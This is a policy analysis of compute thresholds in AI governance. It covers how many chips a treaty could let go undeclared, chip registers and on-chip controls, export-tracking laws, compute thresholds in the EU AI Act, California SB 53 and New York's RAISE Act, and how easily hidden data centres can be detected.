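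Readers have objected that a limit of eight "GPUs", the general term for these chips, sounds like a ban on gaming computers. A contributor to the treaty text replied online that losing the fastest consumer cards would be tolerable, but that covering ordinary laptops would be very costly or impossible.

Another reader thought that even 16 was too low. He took the largest training run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and asked how long 16 H100s would need for it at 16-bit speed and 50% utilisation:

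5 × 10^26 / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,981 years

No ban is likely to last that long. The reader argued that since the largest runs so far had not caused a catastrophe, it should be enough to keep an undeclared cluster from matching them for about 50 years. He allowed for methods to become ten times more efficient, which cuts 1,981 years to 198. Accepting 50 years instead of 198 allows a cluster four times as large, so the limit could be about 64 chips.

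A team member replied that the reader had measured the time to today's largest run, while the draft measures the time to 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less. The team member also thought it better to assume 8-bit arithmetic, which halves all the times, because developers have begun to train with it. Another participant questioned the allowance for better methods, pointing out that the past 50 years had brought far more than a tenfold improvement.

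The table compares the three proposals at 8-bit speed and 50% utilisation, with chips at about $30,000 each.

| Largest undeclared cluster | Cost of chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | $240,000 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 1,980 years |
| 16 H100s | $480,000 | 1 week | 2 years | 990 years |
| 64 H100s | $1.9 million | 43 hours | 6 months | 250 years |

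If the strict threshold is 10^24 FLOP, the team has the stronger argument for its 16-chip limit, because a 64-chip limit would let someone break the ban in six months without ever owning a cluster that had to be declared. The reader is right, however, that 16 chips is far stricter than necessary if the aim is to stop anyone from matching the largest existing runs. They disagree more about whether the ban should be set at 10^24 FLOP than about clusters.

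A limit of 64 chips wouldn't make hidden sites much easier to find either. At 700 watts each, 64 H100s draw about 45 kW, which is still too little for satellites or power monitoring to help. The limit would mainly spare some laboratories and small firms from having to register.

A higher strict threshold would make much more difference. With a ban at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 8,000 chips would need about two years to exceed the limit, as long as 16 chips would need under the draft's threshold. Monitors have a fair chance of finding a site with 8,000 chips. Because the team chose to keep the threshold far below the frontier, it has to look for clusters that it probably cannot find.

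### Surveillance and lost benefits

The draft would give governments broad new powers to register chips, inspect training runs and track researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse these powers for authoritarian ends. They answer that the present course carries a greater danger of this kind, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and conducts extensive surveillance, and suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries.

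That argument is a reply to people who would rather have no agreement. It is weaker against someone who wants a ban at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, which might also prevent superintelligence and would need fewer inspections. To justify the extra surveillance, the team has to rely on its claim that a higher threshold could be too high to prevent superintelligence.

The draft openly acknowledges that it would also deprive people of useful AI and impose costs on industry and the financial markets. To limit the loss, it would let people keep using every existing model, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and let developers adapt them within the post-training limit. The exemptions would let specialised work continue, in some cases above the strict threshold.

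The world would go without the next generation of general models, possibly for decades, because the team wants the halt to last until researchers know how to build a superintelligence safely. Medical and scientific advances that depend on better general models would also be delayed. The size of that loss is as uncertain as the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and the team has not tried to estimate it. The team considers the loss worth accepting because people could recover from a delay but not from extinction.

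## The case for tracking chips so that height matters less

A container with 100 AI chips inside looks much like any other container, and monitors who have to search for it will probably fail. If the factory recorded the serial number of every chip and each owner since then has reported where it went, monitors can instead look up the address, go there and count the chips. Some researchers therefore think that a low threshold is hard to monitor mainly because monitors would have to search for sites, and that governments could avoid most of the searching by tracking chips from the start.

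### Which tasks get harder as the threshold falls

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that chips must be under control wherever there are enough of them to break an agreement. They divide the work into three tasks and expect only one, the search for hidden sites, to become unworkable as the threshold falls.

Checking declared sites and tracking new chips depend much less on the threshold's height. Inspectors at a declared site monitor each chip individually, so their job is much the same whether a breach takes 10,000 chips or 100. A factory can record every chip it makes whatever the threshold is.

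Tracking new chips also narrows the search for hidden chips. If every new chip goes to a declared site, nobody can add to the hidden stock, and monitors only need to look for chips that owners failed to declare when the agreement began.

The threshold still matters somewhat for tracking new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that chips are easier to divert, for example in transit, when a violator needs fewer of them. A hundred H100s fit in 13 servers of the common eight-chip type, which could disappear in one shipment, while 10,000 need 1,250 servers.

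The analysis covers technical feasibility but not law, commerce or national sovereignty. It also doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. That gap is serious because a government that keeps its own register can leave out the chips it wants to hide. The other government would need its own inspectors at the factories, or records from suppliers that neither government controls.

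### Following each chip from the factory

A full register is practical because very few companies can make the parts. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced processors, also dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need to get data fast enough. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

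In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a record follows each chip from manufacture through testing and packaging to installation at a declared site. By default, governments don't let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the system, and they halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track. If tracking failed altogether, governments could stop production of new AI chips by closing only a handful of plants.

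Inspectors would find it easier to catch false records because AI chips and their memory come from separate suppliers. Each type of AI chip needs a known amount of high-bandwidth memory, so a company that left 10,000 chips out of the register would have bought memory for 10,000 more chips than it had registered. To hide them, it would also need help from a memory maker.

Chips made in China would be harder to track. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC produces AI processors for Huawei without extreme-ultraviolet machines, so records from TSMC and ASML would not cover those processors. Large chip plants are difficult to hide, so inspectors would know which ones to visit, but the Chinese government would have to let them in.

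Secret factories might also become feasible if the threshold fell far enough, because a violator could then use fewer and simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider this urgent. They expect any secret factory to be larger than the computing site it supplied, so monitors would lose track of small sites first.

It is less clear how long so few companies will dominate production. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which governments can take advantage of this concentration is already getting shorter.

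### Gathering chips and checking their work

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. Only the MIRI draft treaty would also require owners to move their chips into monitored facilities, which researchers call consolidation. With fewer sites, inspectors could stay at each one permanently. They could also cut the power to a whole site from a single point if they lost confidence in their other checks.

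Consolidation becomes more burdensome as the threshold falls. The MIRI draft would require a university with a cluster of 24 H100s to place it where inspectors could monitor it, while a rule that started at 10,000 chips would exempt the university.

Knowing where chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. Inspectors could install cameras and measure power use and network traffic, but training has much in common with other heavy computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result assumes cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their work.

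Re-running declared work gives stronger evidence. Developers normally save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could choose two successive copies, repeat the training between them on chips they trust with the declared code and data, and check whether they get the later copy. A match would confirm that the declared training took place, but the site might also have done other work.

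To rule that out, inspectors have to add up everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a site's total computing from power meters and other sensors, then comparing it with what the declared work should have needed. They say this still has unsolved technical problems, including how to recognise code and data designed to fool the check.

The height of the threshold matters more here than Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s. The remaining 1% equals the work of 1,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. Monitoring every chip separately avoids the problem only if inspectors can detect a small amount of forbidden work on a chip that otherwise does permitted work.

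Cloud companies already hold some of the necessary records, because they charge customers for each hour on each chip. At the settings used earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours and a run of 10^26 about 28 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the threshold. But customers can divide their work among several companies, so the companies would have to share their totals.

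### Controls built into chips

A meter inside the chip could count operations directly. Baker and colleagues expect built-in controls to eventually leave the smallest margins of error, which would make them especially useful under a low threshold. But these controls are far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least mature.

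One design spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip. Each holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip needs a fresh licence to continue. Ten thousand of these circuits would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to check all the data going in and out. The case is easier to protect than circuits scattered over the whole chip, but the whole system fails if someone defeats that one processor.

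The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs. Adapting them would be the cheapest option, but they were designed to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware. They might be good enough for a regulator dealing with a cooperative company, but a government determined to cheat could probably falsify them.

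*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip controls. Getting them into enough of the world's chips would take another four years. If development began in January 2027, the controls would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An agreement that started before then would have to rely on other checks.

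*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the controls don't have to withstand every attack, as long as tampering leaves visible signs. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. But inspectors have to see a chip to notice these signs, so the controls would help most at sites they already visit.

States would also have to trust the chips' designers. A Chinese official might reasonably worry that an American company had added a secret way to shut down China's computers. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. The security risk is real, although Nvidia has a commercial interest in pointing it out.

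Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by attaching their own devices to the chips. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, examined by both sides, which would intercept data passing between chips to check for undeclared work. Inspectors could fit some versions to existing chips, though the strongest would need redesigned hardware around them. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get round both built-in controls and attached devices unless there is substantial further research.

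### What existed by late 2026

Checking a chip's location is much simpler than measuring its work. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool for audits by the US Commerce Department. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, about one in 200 of the world's advanced AI chips.

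Fleet Intelligence is a small program that runs on the customer's servers and sends data to an Nvidia cloud service. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that it has no built-in satellite positioning and no remote off switch. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool judges location partly by communication delays. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds or less to travel to the chip and back, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the network may be busy.

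These checks should help catch a dealer who resells chips abroad. They are weaker against a government that owns the servers and can alter the software on them.

Smuggling had made the need for tracking clear. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers containing them to a customer in Malaysia (Lowyat.NET, *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). In November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

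Export restrictions on whole countries also hurt honest customers. Baker and colleagues argue that better checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of these restrictions and let American companies sell more. Chipmakers may therefore have a commercial reason to accept tracking, even if they have no interest in a treaty.

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a conflicting account by Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track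 its chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its announcement two weeks later makes the account more believable.

In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing anonymous sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips.

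The requirement could be fairly weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year to impose the rule and a choice of several methods, including location signals and "periodic" inspections at the customer's site. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but her main objection is sensible. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive, so visits need to be random or at very short notice.

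An AI agreement would need much wider coverage than the act, which deals with exports and so would not register chips in American data centres or chips made in China. The act is also concerned with where a chip is, and a developer could break a training limit without moving any chips out of their approved building.

### Chips that nobody tracked

Even a perfect register of new chips would miss old ones that their owners had failed to declare. Sales records identify the owners of most chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million remain unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips in one place would be hard to hide, since they would draw about 1,000 MW, and the missing chips probably belong to many owners.

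The danger depends on the number of untracked chips rather than their share of the total. A register that covered 99% of 20 million chips would leave out 200,000. If the world's stock doubled and the register still covered 99%, it would leave out 400,000.

The table shows how many missing chips would be enough to exceed each strict threshold in 116 days. It treats every chip as an H100 and assumes the worst case, in which one violator has all the missing chips.

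| Strict threshold | Chips needed | Share of 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | 1 in 200,000 |

The threshold's height therefore determines how complete the register has to be. Monitors might account for all but one chip in 200, but accounting for all but one in 200,000 seems out of reach for chips that people bought and resold before anyone kept a register. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, monitors would still have to search for small sites, however well they tracked new chips.

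The problem of hidden chips should shrink over time. If no new chips leak out, the hidden stock can only fall as chips break down. Owners would also find it harder to get spare parts without attracting attention. But better training methods let a violator do more with the chips that survive.

It helps to start tracking chips early, because monitors may later have to look for every chip that companies sold without a record before an agreement. Governments can set up a register before they agree on a threshold, and the register would be useful whatever threshold they choose.

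But registering old chips does not make them easy to monitor. Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace chips that lack secure built-in features, which would be expensive for anyone who had just filled a data centre with them. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialised AI chips. Gaming cards and ordinary processors often have no suitable security features, and people own far too many of them to register. These chips matter little under a high threshold but could matter more if the threshold were low.

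### Training across several sites

A cluster threshold is based on the assumption that a large training run needs a large site. But developers can spread one run over several smaller sites, and a cluster threshold alone might not require the owners to declare any of them.

Rahman (2026) finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the cost of dispersing a training run rises steeply with its size. Dispersal is therefore a bigger problem for a low training threshold than for a high one.

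Registers help because they record chips by owner. A company that buys thousands of chips appears as a large owner even if it keeps them in dozens of buildings, and inspectors can ask what it is using them for. Rahman also recommends forensic accounting, which means searching financial records for purchases that don't fit a company's stated business. Both methods work less well on a government that can buy through front companies or that already had the chips.

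The memory limit in the MIRI draft closes another gap, because a chip's speed and memory don't always rise together. A site can be slow enough to escape a speed limit and still hold a large model. The memory limit requires more of the useful small sites to register, though it doesn't make them any easier to detect.

Whistleblower programmes work less well against a single small site, but splitting a training run across many sites usually means more people know about it. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, unlike most technical checks. These programmes are much harder to run when the violator is a government, because a person who reports a secret project may need protection from the state that ordered it.

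## Thresholds in laws on known companies

When a law only requires known companies to test their models and report their compute, a lower threshold mostly adds paperwork. Ease of monitoring is therefore a weaker reason for a high threshold in these laws than in a treaty. Lawmakers' main stated reason is to spare smaller developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26. A company that can afford the larger run can probably also afford to test the resulting model.

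### What four sets of rules require

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A model normally has to reach 10^23 FLOP to count as one, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German article on the European Commission's guidance. The Act's basic duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data (Uuk 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

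Stricter duties start at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", comparable to those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A provider can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below it. The Commission's power could matter for models like DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the state of the art with only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

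These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the Act may also cover models that their developers never release. Regulators would find those harder to notice because they are not on the market. It is also unclear how thoroughly the Commission will check, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

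In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs about $70,000, which many university departments could pay. Inspectors could hardly enforce such a low threshold if they had to find secret sites, but it is much more practical when developers only have to send a report.

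The order also required owners to report clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. At an H100's 16-bit speed, that means

10^20 / (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The order did not specify a number format, and at 8-bit speed about 50,000 H100s would have been enough. A site with 10,000 H100s would have been far below either figure but could have reached 10^26 FLOP in under eight months at 16-bit speed. The government therefore could not have found every large training run from its list of clusters and had to rely on developers to report them.

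After President Trump revoked the order, two states passed laws with the same training threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places lighter duties on every developer that trains above 10^26 operations and fuller ones on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

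All of these developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The larger ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models might one day need further laws.

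New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a second test of $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes to bring it closer to California's law, including a revenue test of $500 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

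| Rules | Training threshold | Other tests | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Commission can add models below the threshold | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequences | Clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s | Report plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
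| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter, with closer tests then deciding what the developer has to do. Working out a model's compute is cheap, while evaluating its capabilities properly is slow and expensive. EU law already uses a first filter of this kind for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users has to assess its risks, although the number of users doesn't show that it is harmful.

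A compute threshold can include a harmless model or exclude a dangerous one. In the first case, the developer pays for tests that turn out to be unnecessary. It may also have to take precautions before the tests are possible, such as strong security during training, but Heim and Koessler would let it drop these once it had shown the model was safe. In the second case, perhaps nobody tests the model at all. When the duties are light, excluding a dangerous model is the worse mistake, which is a reason to set the threshold fairly low.

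In 2024 Heim and Koessler described three possible heights for a compute threshold. A regulator could cover only models larger than any yet trained, which then meant above 10^26 FLOP. It could also include the best existing models, at 10^25 to 10^26, or go down to 10^24 for a margin of safety. They placed the US executive order in the first group and the AI Act in the second. By late 2025 both thresholds had become more cautious by this measure, although their values had not changed. The largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 covered existing models and one of 10^25 was one-fiftieth of the largest run.

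The argument that a compute threshold is only a first filter, to be followed by tests of the models above it, gives little support to a ban. Under the MIRI draft, a developer without an exemption cannot train a model above the strict threshold and then show that it is harmless, so the people who set the threshold have to get it right without later tests.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

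A filter works only if the regulator has enough staff to examine the models it selects. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many such models there will be. They first projected that the world's total computing for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This figure is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical trend of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

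They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest. For future years, they varied the largest model's share between 5% and 50%, since a smaller share leaves more compute for other large models. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range for each year.

The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

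| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

By the end of 2028, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover only about twice as many models as one of 10^26. Lowering a treaty's threshold by the same factor would force inspectors to look for sites a tenth of the size. The lower threshold therefore adds much less monitoring work for a regulator of known companies than for treaty inspectors, especially if many of the extra models come from companies the regulator already supervises.

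Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the forecast of 23. By April 2025 it had found about 30, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by December, above the forecast's median but within its range.

There is less evidence from 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. That is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 32 new models during 2026, but it is also a prediction, not a count. Reliable counts are difficult because many companies don't publish how much compute they used for their models, so outsiders have to estimate it.

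Kumar and Manning also applied their method to the years 2020 to 2023 and found that all the actual numbers fell within its ranges. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their totals also differ from the number of models that any one law covers. The AI Act doesn't apply to a model available only in China, for example, but it might apply to a company that modifies somebody else's model.

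They also tested a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. The median number of new models above it stays at 14 to 16 a year, which would keep the regulator's work steady. But the threshold would rise with the largest runs, so new models trained with a given amount of compute would eventually fall outside the rules even if they were no safer than before.

The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged it to update the threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

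### The objection that compute selects the wrong models

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) questions whether a compute threshold at any level is a good way to pick out risky models. If compute is a poor measure of risk, raising or lowering the threshold only replaces one badly chosen group of models with another. The paper draws on the essay by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at Cohere, a company that sells language models.

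Part of the argument is that compute is only loosely linked to capability, since developers can also improve a model with cleaner data or a better design. Cohere cites Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

The gap between the two models is smaller in compute than in parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. Estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. The better model, Llama-3 8B, therefore used about a fifth of the compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. A compute threshold could still fall between the two and cover only the weaker model.

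Cohere also argues that capability doesn't determine risk. A model that searches a historical database may be harmless, while a similar model that summarises hospital notes could injure someone. Cohere's paper compares compute to wattage, from which an inspector can't tell whether the electricity is running a refrigerator or flowing through a dangling live wire. Cohere adds that developers may stay just under a threshold and improve their models in other ways, and that safety teams may neglect present harms such as bias and misinformation.

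*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, replies that these thresholds are meant for dangers that have not yet appeared, such as a model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon. Such abilities will probably appear first in the most advanced language models, which have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The article accepts that other rules should deal with racial bias and fake sexual images. This argument answers much of the point about hospitals, but it supports thresholds only as a filter for the first dangerous models, because smaller models may later gain the same abilities and fall below the threshold.

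The alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. Regulators can't know how many people use a model until its developer releases it, which is too late if they want to test it first. They could ask for capability tests on every new model, but Transformer argues that the cost would ruin many start-ups, and most of the tests would be on models that nobody expects to be dangerous. Cohere suggests selecting models that score near the top of regularly updated tests, but like other capability tests, these come only after training and are easier to game.

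Cohere mainly asks for other measures alongside compute thresholds, and doesn't want to abolish the thresholds altogether. The AI Act partly meets this request by letting the Commission consider how many users a model has when deciding whether to apply the stricter duties. User numbers suit duties that begin after release, such as reporting incidents, but they help little in deciding which models to test first.

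### Rules for companies instead of models

Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked whether cost and compute were the right basis for regulation. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept a compute threshold but tied its heavier duties to company revenue. Earlier in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed going further by regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research, regardless of how much compute they use for any one model.

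One advantage is that a company's security, staff and internal use of AI affect the risk from all its models, so regulators can examine them together. The trigger is also easier to check, because auditors and tax authorities already examine revenue and spending, while few officials have experience of auditing FLOP. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI similarly advises EU regulators to focus enforcement on the few providers that develop the most capable models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

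A revenue test would miss a new company that had raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything. California reduces this problem by applying the lighter duties to any developer above 10^26 operations, and a spending test would avoid it. But both revenue and spending tests would miss a small firm that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, and a compute threshold might too.

### What counts towards the total

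A developer close to a threshold needs to know which computing to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, says there is no agreed standard for this. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long run in which a model learns from general data. They leave out test runs and all post-training.

Heim and Koessler recommend this narrow count because it is simple. When they wrote, post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and they knew of only one model where it exceeded 14%. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If each took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would exceed California's threshold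 but pre-training alone would not.

SB 53 includes both, along with any other material changes the developer makes. The AI Act's count is broader and covers all work meant to improve a model before release, including producing synthetic data, which is text or other material that one model generates to train another.

Generating synthetic data can account for most of the total compute used to develop a model. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate 10 trillion tokens and trains a new 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^13, or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times the compute of the training alone and not far below the EU threshold.

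Someone could argue that the compute used to train the large model should also count, because the small one learned from it. Adding Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take the total above 10^25. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 separately covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

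Lawmakers also have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as new if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead normally treat a company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Without such a rule, thousands of companies that make small changes to free models might have to report.

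Some designs make it easy to use the wrong number of parameters when estimating training compute. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the parameters in use. Mistakenly including all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

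Cohere raises the harder case of a product that passes work from one model to another. Adding up the compute of all the models may exaggerate the product's danger, but counting each model separately may miss what they can do together.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether anyone else can verify the answer.

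## How small a hidden facility can be found

Unlike regulators of known companies, two states that distrust each other have to search for hidden sites, so the lowest threshold they can enforce depends partly on the smallest site monitors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which an enforcement method stops working the "enforcement breaking point". For the search for hidden sites, they place it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody deliberately conceals the site.

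Monitors can look for hidden facilities in satellite images, aerial photographs and electricity records, or rely on documents and informants. Images are useful mainly because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and much of the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. A 10 MW site gives off as much heat as 5,000 electric room heaters. Smaller sites need less cooling, and below about 10 MW their cooling equipment looks like that of ordinary buildings.

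The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The counts of data centres come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Similar buildings or power users | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large banks of chillers or cooling towers | Other large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters | No separate estimate |
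| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, factories, large hospitals | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

### Sites with 100,000 chips

Outsiders can learn a lot about sites of this size from images that anyone can buy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the group's catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI lists 99 sites. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW for computing and is about as fast as 1.5 million H100s.

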